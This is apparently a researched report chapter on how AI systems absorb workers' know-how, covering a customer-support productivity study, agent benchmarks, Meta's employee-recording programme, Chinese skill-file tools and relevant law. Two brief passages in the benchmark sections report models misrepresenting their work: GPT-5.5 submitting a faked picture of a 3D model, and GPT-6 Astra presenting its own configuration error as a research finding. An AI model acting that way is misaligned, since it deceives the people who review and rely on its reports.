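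The company used a tool built on GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that is far weaker than current ones. The tool's maker fine-tuned the model on past chats labelled with outcomes, such as whether the worker had solved the problem and how long it took, and gave more weight to chats by top performers. During a new chat, the tool suggested replies and links to the company's documentation, which the worker could use, edit or ignore. It made no suggestions on topics where it had too little training data.

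The company introduced the tool gradually because its budget was limited and only two people taught the three-hour introductory course. The share of the average team with access rose from about 5% in October 2020 to about 70% in January 2021, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare workers who had the tool with those still waiting for it. But managers decided who went first, and the workers who got the tool were already somewhat better than those who never did. To account for this, the researchers measured how much each person's own results changed, which lowered the estimated gain from 24% to 15%. A small pilot in which the company assigned the tool at random gave similar results.

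The average worker went from solving 1.97 problems an hour to about 2.27, and customers were as satisfied as before. The gain depended heavily on the worker.

| Support workers | Change in problems solved per hour |
|---|---|
| All | +0.30 (15%) |
| Least skilled fifth | +0.5 (36%) |
| Most skilled fifth | No clear change |
| Less than a month in the job | +0.7 |
| More than a year in the job | No effect |

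Newcomers solved about 1.8 problems an hour at first. Without the tool, they took eight to ten months to reach 2.5 an hour, but with it they took two months. After five months with the tool, they were solving more than three an hour. A company that can train people this quickly depends less on the workers it already has. But most people learn this job within a year, while the accounts specialist has spent eleven years learning hers.

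### Did the know-how move?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that the tool picked up the best workers' habits and passed them on to the others. If so, the weaker workers should have started to write more like the best ones. The researchers tested this by scoring pairs of texts for similarity of meaning, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). Without the tool, chats by the most and least skilled workers scored 0.55, and this didn't change over time. With the tool, the score rose to 0.61. A top performer's own chats from before and after the tool's introduction scored only 0.67 against each other, so the weaker workers had closed about half of the gap one could reasonably expect them to close. They had also changed their language more than the top performers had. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, because customers may also have started to ask about different things.

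The tool occasionally stopped working for anything from a few minutes to a few hours, which made it possible to test whether workers had learned from its suggestions or merely copied them. During these outages, their chats were 15% to 25% shorter than before they had the tool. The improvement was small when an outage came one month after a worker got access, and larger after three months. It appeared only among workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start. Outages were rare and may have coincided with easier questions, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that workers had learned some of the know-how. If so, switching off the tool would not restore the top performers' old advantage.

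It is less clear whose know-how it was. The tool gave the staff links to documentation, which is codified knowledge, and improved the English of people who were mostly not native speakers. It had also learned to associate phrases like "Happy to help you get this fixed asap" with good outcomes. The study didn't compare it with a tool trained without the top performers' chats, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from those chats. Part of the gain may have come from the model's general knowledge, as in the tutoring study, though GPT-3 had much less of it.

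The results by topic are more informative about firm-specific knowledge. Questions about payroll and accounts made up half of all chats, and the tool shortened these by about 10%. It shortened chats on moderately rare topics by 14%, and those on the rarest by 11%. An individual worker seldom sees a moderately rare problem, such as an unusual deduction from wages, but such problems come up often in a company with thousands of support workers. The tool could pool these workers' experience and make it available to whoever needed it next.

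The accounts department has much less experience to pool. The haulier's surcharge rarely changes, and only the specialist deals with it. A software supplier that serves many firms could learn to recognise forged invoices from thousands of examples, but other firms' records would contain nothing about the foundry's ten days.

### The workers who supplied the examples

The best support workers did slightly worse with the tool. Their speed barely changed, but they solved a slightly smaller share of problems and their customers were a little less satisfied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool's recommendations distracted them, or that they accepted an adequate reply instead of taking the time to write a better one. They still followed the recommendations more often over time, and this increase was as fast as among their less skilled colleagues. Their growing reliance on the tool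 could eventually harm it too, since it learns from their chats. The researchers found no decline in its quality during the short period they studied.

The top performers' bonuses depended on targets such as chats per hour, even though their chats had also become training data. One manager told the researchers that some contact centres now have highly skilled workers review the tool's suggestions and write better ones. Those workers are still valuable to the firm, but their job is somewhat different.

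None of this shows that the company could have done without its top performers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages, hiring, or how the mix of skills changed, and nobody removed the top performers to see what would happen. The product was also fairly stable. When a tax rule or software changes, somebody has to solve the new problems before the tool has any examples to learn from.

There are some signs that the company needed its senior people less. Customers used to ask to speak to a manager in about 6% of chats, and that share fell by almost a quarter. If the same happened in the accounts department, fewer invoices would reach the specialist. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also estimate that the company could have handled the same number of problems in 12% fewer hours.

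With a 12% saving, a firm with a hundred people in a job could manage with 88, and it wouldn't matter much which twelve left. A firm with only one specialist would still need her, although it might give her other work for half a day a week. American contact centres are also used to managing without particular individuals, because they lose around 60% of their staff every year by industry estimates, at a cost of $10,000 to $20,000 per person.

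### When the advice doesn't help

Later experiments have used better models, with mixed results. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. It too found signs that AI can disrupt how top performers work. The paper describes the earlier study's results as consistent with the spread of good practices. That wording is fair, because novices could also have become faster for other reasons.

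AI advice can even widen the gap between strong and weak performers. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023) gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser built on GPT-4. They found no effect on average, but owners whose businesses had been doing well improved, while those who had been struggling did worse. A support worker gets a suggested reply to the question on the screen, but a business owner has to choose a problem to ask about and then judge whether the advice suits the business. A new accounts clerk would sometimes be in the owner's position, because he would have to know when to doubt the model's advice to pay an invoice.

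People are often bad at this. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than a hundred experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, showed gains. Answering a customer is mostly writing, whereas a clerk who holds an invoice is making a decision, so the support desk is a rather favourable example for advised beginners. However, most of the experiments used older AI systems, and a clerk can reasonably rely more on a better one.

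### Projects for strangers

The best-known measure of agents working alone is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It contains 240 freelance projects, such as animations, architectural drawings and data analyses, most of them from people who find work through the website Upwork. Each comes with the client's brief, the necessary files and a professional's finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the brief and the files, and trained evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

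In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.3% for the next best model. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had risen about sixteenfold in just over a year.

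Some of this progress came from the way people used the models. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese account of the summer's results, a second agent played a demanding client. It opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back until it accepted the work or the project reached its spending limit, which was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. A firm could set up its own agents the same way, so the results are no less relevant.

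The researchers also tried to replace the human evaluators with AI, but the AI evaluators overstated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a fake picture of a three-dimensional model, and an evaluator could detect the fake only by opening the model itself. For the projects it can complete, an agent may therefore replace the freelancer before it can replace the person who accepts the work.

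The index measures skill much more than inside knowledge. A freelancer is a stranger to the client, so the client has to put everything important into the brief. Mazeika and colleagues made sure of this by collecting the brief and files from the professional who had done the work and asking for anything that was missing. They also left out projects that required contact with other people.

A firm could write such a brief for some of the specialist's work. It could ask a freelancer to build a spreadsheet that finds duplicate invoices, and an agent could probably build it today. But a brief for deciding which invoices to hold would have to mention the haulier, the foundry, the foreman's opinion of the last steel delivery and how late a payment can be before an old partner takes offence. A firm that could write all this down would already have extracted most of what she knows.

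So even a score of 100% would not show that an agent could do her job. A low score is also weak evidence that it couldn't, because many of the projects require visual design or sound editing, which she never does, and an agent that fails at those may still be very good at reading invoices.

### Work that depends on the organisation

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, has tested agents on its own staff's work. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write that six models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and were held to the same standards, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch*. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Had a person submitted any of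 the results, they would still have had to revise it or start again.

An agent can score 65% without finishing any tasks. If a task has ten requirements and an agent meets each one 90% of the time, it will meet all ten only about 35% of the time, assuming its failures are unrelated. Some requirements are also much harder than others. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had more trouble turning them into feasible experiments.

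In one trial experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. In another task, Fable 5.1 had to design a chart in Epoch's usual style and was given many examples. It put in so much information that readers would have struggled to understand the chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one.

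Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks and worse when they had to use judgement or infer a pattern from examples. An agent would learn the specialist's know-how largely from examples, so this weakness matters more for her job than the average score does. However, eleven tasks from one small research organisation are not much to generalise from. Charts also have no right answer for a model to check itself against, whereas a supplier will tell an agent within days if it has held the wrong invoice.

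The results also suggest that a job might shrink one task at a time. Epoch removed one task, making basic charts, from the test because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right on the first attempt, and it has partly automated that task in its daily work. This can happen without replacing a whole employee, and the person who used to make the charts may welcome it. After enough such changes, three people might be able to do the work of four.

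Newer models haven't yet changed the overall result. Hong (2026) repeated the test for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of six models met the standard for Epoch's employees, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch's general ranking of AI capabilities. Models also had trouble in the simulated office projects when records contradicted each other. An agent in a real accounts department would have to both find the current facts and apply the firm's own standards to them.

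The model would also have to improve with experience, as a new clerk does. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a test in July in which models repeatedly played Earthborne Rangers, a complicated board game. Epoch AI saw little evidence that they learned from their mistakes. Models have become much better since, and a firm can compensate by updating an agent's notes after each error. But someone has to notice the errors, and in the accounts department that is usually the specialist.

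Such tests may cover only part of a job. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton business school, considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he adds that this leaves out dealing with other people and the physical world, and that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs. The specialist's other tasks include calming the owner of the foundry and walking to the warehouse to ask the foreman about the steel.

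### Who still steers

Software companies have gone furthest in giving work to agents, but much can still remain for people to do. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share was 25% in October 2024. Google's developers review the AI-written code. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, examined its own work in October 2026. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

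The laboratory also reported no significant speed-up in its overall progress at that time. However, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI that helps to build its successors as a major factor in its growing capabilities. His statement is compatible with the 88%, since an agent can do most of the work on a change and still need a person to direct it.

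The figure doesn't show how much the person had to do, or whether it had to be someone with experience. Suppose an agent is tidying up the payments program at the packaging-machinery firm, and the programmer tells it to leave the rounding rule for supplier 214 alone. This takes her five seconds, but nobody else at the firm would have known to say it. On another change, a recent graduate might spend an afternoon correcting the agent's work. Each counts as one change with human help, although only the first depends on the programmer's knowledge.

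If most of the human contribution is like the graduate's afternoon, better models will probably take over much of it, and until then the firm can hire anyone competent. If it is mostly like the five-second remark, the firm will still need the few people who can make such remarks, but for much less of their time. It might then keep one experienced programmer to steer the work that five used to do, and lay off the other four. The one who stayed would be harder to replace than before.

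### Firms that changed their minds

Some companies have replaced people with AI and later reconsidered. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer-service workers. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna started hiring again so that customers could always reach a person, but it kept the assistant.

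Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision much faster. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing a system that answers phone calls. It cancelled the cuts in August and admitted that it had not considered everything it should have. According to the workers' union, calls had been increasing, and team leaders had been answering phones themselves.

Other companies reported larger cuts without any such regret. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that AI agents had allowed it to reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce sells such agents to other companies, so it had good reason to advertise the result.

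These cases are weak evidence that firms can't do without human experience, though they are often cited as proof. The bank seems to have made an ordinary planning mistake by misjudging how much work there was. Klarna's customers may have missed the know-how of experienced staff, or they may have wanted to talk to a person. All three companies were replacing people in customer service, where many workers do the same job, and none of them published a comparison that would settle the question. News reports also give a distorted picture of how often firms regret such decisions, because public reversals attract coverage, while a firm that pays a few more wrong invoices each year may not notice the loss.

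The cases show that a firm may find out about a mistake only after it has acted, which could be expensive with the accounts specialist. Suppose she costs €60,000 a year, and a junior clerk with a model costs €35,000. If the model is good enough, letting her go saves €25,000 a year. If it isn't, the firm has to find and train someone like her, which could easily cost a year's salary, or €60,000, based on Jäger and colleagues' estimates. With a 30% chance of failure, the expected cost is €18,000 and the expected saving in the first year is €17,500, so the firm could expect to save money only if the arrangement lasted beyond the first year.

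The firm could reduce the risk by running the model alongside the specialist for six months before deciding whether to replace her. This would delay a saving of €12,500, but it might prevent a loss of €60,000. She would have to make her decisions without seeing the model's, and somebody would have to find out afterwards which had been right. At 20 held invoices a month, the firm would have about 120 new cases for comparison, perhaps including a forgery.

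## What are employers recording, and how have workers and the law responded?

A firm testing a model against its accounts specialist for six months may want to record her work in more detail than usual, down to her clicks and keystrokes. Most employers say little about what they collect. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has made the best-known large-scale attempt to collect such data. The attempt is well known partly because Meta's employees passed so many internal messages to journalists.

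### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In April 2026 Meta told its staff that it was installing recording software on work computers in the United States, under a programme called the Model Capability Initiative. According to Fortune's *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI* (2026), the software would capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on a fixed list of work apps and websites. RTÉ's *Why every click you make at work*, an academic commentary, reports that the list included hundreds of sites, among them Slack, LinkedIn and Wikipedia.

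The stated purpose was to train agents. According to an internal announcement, AI models were good at research and coding but still had trouble with simple tasks such as choosing from a dropdown menu or using keyboard shortcuts. In a memo quoted in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them.

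Meta promised to use the recordings only to train models, never for performance reviews. It said it had safeguards for sensitive content, but it didn't let anyone refuse. "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop," Bosworth told an employee who asked. Gmail was on the list, and he suggested that people with concerns might avoid checking personal email at work. The same week, Meta confirmed it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce.

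Employees worried that the software would record passwords, immigration documents and medical details, and some feared that they were training their replacements. Their petition, which a user called zeroonetwothree shared as *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative*, demanded that Meta stop collecting such data for AI training. It also complained that leadership had not provided a completed privacy review when staff asked for one. Bosworth had told them that the project had passed a review, so Meta may have done one but not shown it to them.

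In May, flyers appeared in meeting rooms and beside vending machines at several American offices. The flyers called the programme an "Employee Data Extraction Factory", according to The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026). Some British employees began a campaign to join a union. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the recordings at a staff meeting. He said that models learn from "watching really smart people do things" and that no human was looking at the data, Common Dreams reported.

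Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* reports that Meta partly relented in June, letting employees pause the software for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for a full exemption. By then more than 1,500 had signed the petition. The memo did not explain who would qualify for an exemption, as The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* points out, so it is hard to tell how much the offer would help employees.

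On 22 June Meta suspended the programme after an employee filed a formal security complaint. The employee had found that everyone at the company could open data from the recordings. According to Quartz, the data included private conversations and information about people's performance, and one employee mentioned tax and medical records. Meta rated the incident 2 on a scale from 0, the most severe, to 5, and said it had no indication that anyone had improperly looked at the data. Bosworth later said that a researcher had put a processed version of the data in the wrong place, and that no outsider had broken in.

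The programme was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta said it hadn't cancelled the programme and that taking part would be optional if it returned. By this time the petition had more than 1,800 signatures, and Meta had not disclosed whether it had trained any model on the recordings. It is unclear whether Meta has since restarted the programme.

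### Dropdown menus and judgement

Bosworth gave a second reason for the programme's difficulties, which matters more for the accounts specialist. In an interview described in The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*, he said that Meta had been collecting too much similar data and that "variance is far more important than a high volume of the same thing." He said this was why Meta let more people opt out a couple of weeks after the launch. But the June memo came about two months after the launch and gave employees' concerns as the reason.

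His technical point is plausible either way. Nearly everyone at Meta knows how to use a dropdown menu, so the ten-thousandth recording of it adds almost nothing. This skill is tacit in that nobody writes it down, but it doesn't make anyone expensive to lose. A firm that wanted to copy its accounts specialist would need recordings of her rare decisions instead.

However, the same software can collect both. A log that records how she opens a menu also records that she checked the supplier's previous invoice first. Staff therefore had to rely on Meta's promise about how it would use the data, and the exposure in June gave them reason to doubt that it could keep such promises.

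### Colleague Skill

In China, the public argument began with Colleague Skill, the free program that turns a departing colleague's records into a skill file. Tianyi Zhou, a 24-year-old engineer at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, released it on 30 March 2026. He told the Shanghai news outlet The Paper that he had made it on a whim in less than four hours. Its slogan was that it would turn cold farewells into "warm skills", and its GitHub description said it would give departing colleagues "cyber-immortality".

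Many people treated the program as a dark joke about their own jobs. They made versions of their bosses, their former partners and Steve Jobs. The World of Chinese (2026) reports that others joked that certain colleagues would only make the AI worse. But the program does run, and Zhou also gave a serious reason for it, to keep the knowledge a team loses when somebody leaves.

The program accepts screenshots as well as messages from Slack and the Chinese office apps Feishu and DingTalk. It might, for example, extract from an engineer's review comments the rule that login checks and exposed personal data come before minor issues. If the result is wrong, the user can type something like "he would not say that", and the program revises the file and keeps the old version.

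Zhou and colleagues have not tested whether such files improve anyone's work. They write that responsible use requires the person's explicit participation and must not be mandatory. The program can't enforce either condition, because anyone with access to a colleague's messages can upload them.

### What Chinese employers have done

The popularity of Colleague Skill shows little about what employers do. In the clearest documented case, a gaming media company in Shandong province built a digital copy of a human-resources specialist, with his consent, after he had resigned. *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (Hou, 2026) reports that the copy introduces itself as the former employee's avatar, answers routine questions, prepares slides and spreadsheets, and sends out interview invitations. The Jerusalem Post reports that a current employee called it "a bit clumsy" and said it could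 handle only simple instructions.

Almost any office assistant built on a language model can make slides and send invitations, so the copy may contain very little of what the specialist knew. The company has not published a comparison with an assistant that never saw his records.

Other employers ask people to write down their methods while they still work there. For *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry on Working*, Luo, Tang and Han interviewed a student whose internship at a large Chinese technology company was meant to involve writing animation scripts. She spent it teaching a model to write them more like a human, which often took longer than writing them herself. Another intern had to hand over a set of AI skills before leaving. People in the industry told Hou that some companies require skill files from all staff and rank people by how many they have.

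These accounts come from a handful of people, several of them using false names. They establish that the practice exists, but nobody has counted how many firms do it. China Daily also mentions a worker who claimed to have trained an AI and then lost their job to it, but calls the claim unverified.

Luo and colleagues also describe a former video editor, Li Yao (a pseudonym), who found out almost a year after resigning that the company was still using an AI copy of her voice in advertisements without her consent. The copy reproduced her voice but not her judgement as an editor, so this is a different kind of replacement, though it raises some of the same legal questions.

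### Keeping something back

Within a week of Colleague Skill's success, Deng Xiaoxian, an AI product manager with a law degree, released a tool to counter it called anti-distillation.skill. Distillation means training one model on the output of another, and Chinese internet users now apply the word to people. An employee whose manager wants a skill file can run the file through Deng's tool before handing it over. The tool removes the useful parts, leaves a file that looks professional, and saves the original privately for the employee.

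China Daily tried the tool on the advice to open a feature article with a character in a specific scene and let their dialogue or a critical decision reveal the theme. The tool turned this into a remark that an opening can take different forms, depending on the effect the writer wants. It would presumably turn the accounts specialist's rule about the haulier into something like "check transport invoices with appropriate care".

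Luo and colleagues report that Deng's tool attracted more than 4 million views in four days, but views don't show how many employees used it on their managers. Another tool, keep-a-hand.skill, helps people decide which parts of their work to document and which to keep to themselves. Its developer recommends documenting standard procedures but not the judgement involved in the work.

This kind of resistance works only for knowledge the firm has to ask for. The specialist can write a useless skill file, but the firm already has ten years of her decisions on its server. If it tests her file on 500 past invoices, it will soon notice that the rules catch almost nothing. She has more control over her knowledge of the foundry's owner and her reasons for distrusting a letterhead, because the records contain little of either.

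Withholding knowledge has drawbacks too. A file that is useless to the model is just as useless to the colleague who covers for her in August. Employers can usually instruct staff to document their work, so somebody who deliberately submits nonsense may risk a warning or dismissal.

### Selling records of past work

AI developers also get examples of office work from people they don't employ. RTÉ's commentary cites reports that OpenAI asked contractors, through a company called Handshake AI, to upload real files from their current and past jobs, including spreadsheets, presentations and code. WIRED, which first reported the story in January 2026, said that OpenAI wanted to compare its agents with human professionals, and that it told contractors to remove confidential and personal information before uploading. By these accounts, the contractors were responsible for deciding what was confidential.

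More often, developers pay experts to produce new examples. Scale AI, a data company 49% owned by Meta, pays clinicians up to $120 an hour to write diagnostic questions and rank a model's answers. It has more than 700,000 contributors with advanced degrees. In China, Alibaba and ByteDance platforms pay 100 to 500 yuan (roughly €12 to €60) for tasks such as drafting legal advice or assessing whether a company is profitable. Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) reports that a task can take hours and that the platforms keep broad rights to reuse the work. In June 2026, China's National Data Administration called for more industry experts to help prepare training data.

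This market makes it harder for the specialist to protect her knowledge by keeping quiet, because accountants elsewhere can sell worked examples of forged invoices. They can't sell examples involving her firm's haulier, so she can withhold firm-specific knowledge more effectively than general skill, although general skill would help her most in finding another job.

### Why employers want the knowledge

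A firm may want its specialist's know-how in writing even if it plans no layoffs, because she could fall ill or retire. Jäger and colleagues' estimates suggest that losing such a specialist is expensive even for a small company. Banks face this problem on a larger scale as the people who understand their COBOL programs retire. Luo and colleagues describe continuity as the aim of much of the Chinese activity too.

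Safety is another reason to record what workers know. An engineer at a cloud computing company in Seattle said that the company had put its team's security rules into skills, so that an agent makes the same initial checks on all new code. The engineer stressed that the skills contained the whole team's experience and didn't copy any one person. In a factory, it would be dangerous if only one operator knew that a certain valve tends to stick. Similarly, a firm that depends on one person to detect payment fraud has no protection while she is on holiday, or if she commits the fraud herself.

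Workers benefit from some of this recording. If the haulier's double billing is in a file, nobody has to phone the specialist on holiday to ask about it. But these reasons justify only limited recording. To keep operating after she leaves, the firm needs her rules and the cases behind them, which it can collect with her help. It doesn't need every keystroke. Meta, by contrast, wanted recordings from many people because it was developing agents that could work for anyone.

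### Who owns the records?

The employer usually owns what its staff write at work. Under the US Copyright Act, something an employee creates as part of the job is a "work made for hire", and the employer counts as its author unless the two have agreed otherwise in writing. British law also makes the employer the first owner. In Germany the employee remains the author, but the employer generally gets the rights it needs to use the work.

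This covers the specialist's emails and reports but not the method behind them, because American copyright law expressly excludes ideas, procedures and methods of operation. Copyright therefore doesn't stop anyone who has access to the know-how from using it. The firm can't use it to stop her from checking for duplicate bills in her next job, and she can't use it to stop the firm from putting the same check into a skill file.

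Contractors who upload old spreadsheets face more serious consequences. The files usually belong to their former employer, even with the client's name removed, so a contractor who is paid for one may be selling someone else's property. The contractor may also have signed a confidentiality agreement.

### Trade secrets and general skill

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An employee who leaves may take her skill to a competitor but not her employer's trade secrets, and courts have long had to distinguish the two.

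In an English case, *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler*, a sales manager left a company that sold fresh chickens from refrigerated vans and set up a competing business, where several of the salespeople joined him. The company sued them for using what they knew about its customers, routes and prices. In 1986 the Court of Appeal ruled against the company. An employee must keep such information confidential while working for the firm, but afterwards only trade secrets and similarly sensitive information remain protected.

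The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 takes a similar position, giving employers no ground for limiting employees' use of "experience and skills honestly acquired in the normal course of their employment". In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of the same year does not let federal courts bar someone from taking a new job. Any conditions they place on the job must rest on evidence that the person is likely to misuse a secret, not just on her knowing one.

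The specialist's ability to spot forgeries is clearly a skill under these rules. The terms that the buyer is negotiating with the steel supplier may well be a trade secret. Knowing that the haulier double-bills falls somewhere in between, but a competitor would be unlikely to pay for that knowledge. Writing down what the specialist knows could help the firm claim more of it as a trade secret, because a confidential skill file with a date and a list of authorised readers is much easier to defend in court than a hunch.

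All these rules concern what an employee may take with her when she leaves. They protect her freedom to use her skill elsewhere but don't give her an exclusive right to it, so they don't stop her employer from copying it beforehand.

### Data protection and works councils in Europe

European law gives her more influence over the copying itself, because records of her work are also her personal data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer needs a legal basis for processing personal data, must have a specific purpose, and may collect only what that purpose requires. Consent is rarely a good basis at work, because European data protection authorities consider it unlikely that employees can freely refuse their employer. So a firm would usually have to argue that it has a legitimate interest in the data, that it can't achieve the same aim with less data, and that its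 interest outweighs the effect on staff.

The analysis of 2,000 invoices might pass this test, because the analyst could leave out unrelated messages. Continuous keystroke logging would be much harder to defend. In December 2024 the French regulator, CNIL, fined a property company €40,000 for software that measured employees' inactivity and regularly took screenshots. It had earlier fined Amazon €32 million for what it called an excessively intrusive system for monitoring warehouse staff. Both companies were measuring performance, so the decisions don't settle how regulators would treat recordings used only for training.

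Employers must tell staff about monitoring, but telling them doesn't make it legal. In 2017 Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled that an employer had acted unlawfully by recording a web developer's every keystroke. The employer had announced that it would monitor its computers, but it had no concrete suspicion of a crime or another serious breach of duty, which the court required for this kind of logging.

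Many German firms also have a works council, a body of representatives elected by the staff. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology to monitor behaviour or performance. If they can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, so the council would still have a say even if the employer promised, as Meta did, to keep the recordings out of performance reviews. In Italy, an employer generally needs an agreement with staff representatives or permission from the labour inspectorate to introduce such systems. This is less strict than the outright ban on keystroke monitoring for productivity that Doolpa's *Meta Launches MCI* (2026) describes.

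Meta installed its software only in the United States, but an American employee's screen also shows messages from colleagues in Dublin. According to HR Grapevine (2026), Meta said it had told staff in other countries when their messages might be recorded. This raised the question of whether the recordings complied with the GDPR, because the notice gave European employees no way to refuse.

European employees also have the right to ask what their employer holds about them and why. RTÉ's commentary recommends such requests, particularly when staff make them together. It also argues that a tool like Meta's would be "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act, which would require employers to assess its risks and inform staff in advance. But that category covers AI systems that evaluate workers or make decisions about them, so software that only records data to train a different system might fall outside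 it. According to the commentary, these rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to postpone them until as late as December 2027.

### The United States

American employers have far more freedom. They can generally monitor company-provided devices for purposes such as security and training, according to a WIRED article that ataraxya reposted on a forum. WIRED considered it new for employers to use this power to build datasets for AI agents. Previously, developers had usually recorded volunteers, whom they sometimes paid.

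The main federal law, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, forbids intercepting messages unless one of the people communicating has consented. Employers typically get this consent through a computer-use policy that new staff have to accept. New York has required written notice of electronic monitoring since 2022. Since 2023, employees in California, where Meta has its headquarters, have been able to ask what personal information a large employer has collected and, with exceptions, to have it deleted. None of these laws gives workers a general right to refuse the recording.

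The National Labor Relations Act protects most workers below the level of supervisor when they act together to improve their working conditions. Engadget's *Meta employees are protesting the company's mouse tracking program* reports that the Meta petition relied on this protection. If workers have a union, their employer may have to negotiate with it before it starts monitoring staff. In 1997 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that Colgate-Palmolive should have bargained with its union before installing hidden cameras at a factory. An employer has no such duty where there is no union, and staff can only put pressure on it.

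In 2025, California's legislature passed a bill that would have gone somewhat further by restricting the use of automated systems in decisions to discipline or dismiss workers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Even that bill would not have stopped an employer from training a model on its employees' work.

### Lawyers and courts in China

Chinese lawyers broadly agree that the employer owns the documents, but are less certain about the know-how in them. Meng Zedong, a lawyer in Beijing, told China Daily that designs and technical plans belong to the company, while a person's way of thinking and work experience are part of their privacy. Zhang Linghan, a law professor, also distinguishes work data from the abilities a person develops over many years. Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University calls the question a grey area and advises companies and employees to settle it in their contracts. But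 an applicant who needs the job will probably sign whatever contract the company has drafted.

China's Personal Information Protection Law lets an employer process staff data without consent if this is necessary for managing its personnel, for example to pay wages. Luo and colleagues report that lawyers disagree on whether a digital copy of a former employee meets this condition. The copy's connection to personnel management seems weak, since the firm no longer employs the person.

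One ruling resembles the video editor's case. A voice actress had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which owned the recordings and gave them to a software company to make an artificial voice. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that owning the recordings did not include the right to clone her voice, and awarded her 250,000 yuan. The reasoning could help other employees whose voice or manner the public can recognise. It would be much harder to apply to a rule about steel invoices, because nobody could identify the worker from the rule.

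Other decisions protect the job. Beijing's labour authorities published a case in December 2025 about a man who had collected map data by hand until his company switched to AI and dismissed him. The company argued that circumstances had changed so much that it could no longer keep to the contract, which Chinese law accepts as a ground for dismissal. The arbitration panel rejected this argument because the company had chosen to adopt AI and could not pass the risk of that choice on to the worker. The government has since become more cautious. *China's AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson, 2026) quotes guidelines of 23 October 2026 that ask local authorities to "exercise prudence" over how fast labour-intensive industries adopt AI.

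Workers who want to use these rights first have to find out whether their employer trained a model on their data. Yu Zehui, a Beijing lawyer, told Luo and colleagues that companies rarely admit to this, and that it is just as hard to prove that the training led to a layoff. Former employees no longer have access to the firm's systems and can only guess from what the model produces, so the video editor spends her evenings scrolling through advertisements to check for her own voice.

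### Paying for what the firm copies

Some Chinese scholars would rather give workers a share of the proceeds. Wang Tianyu, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposes "data dividends" for people whose skills a company has extracted, because copying their skills makes the company's data more valuable and may make them less employable. American film actors already have something similar under their union's 2023 agreement with the studios, which requires a studio to get an actor's consent and pay the actor when it creates a digital replica of them.

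A replica copies one recognisable person, so it is fairly clear whom to pay. The accounts department's skill file combines the specialist's decisions with the foreman's warnings and the analyst's corrections, so payment for it is harder to divide. Dividing payment for a model trained on thousands of people's work would be harder still. It would be simpler for the specialist to agree on a fee before she hands over her knowledge, while the firm still needs her to explain it.

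## What does economic theory predict for pay and control?

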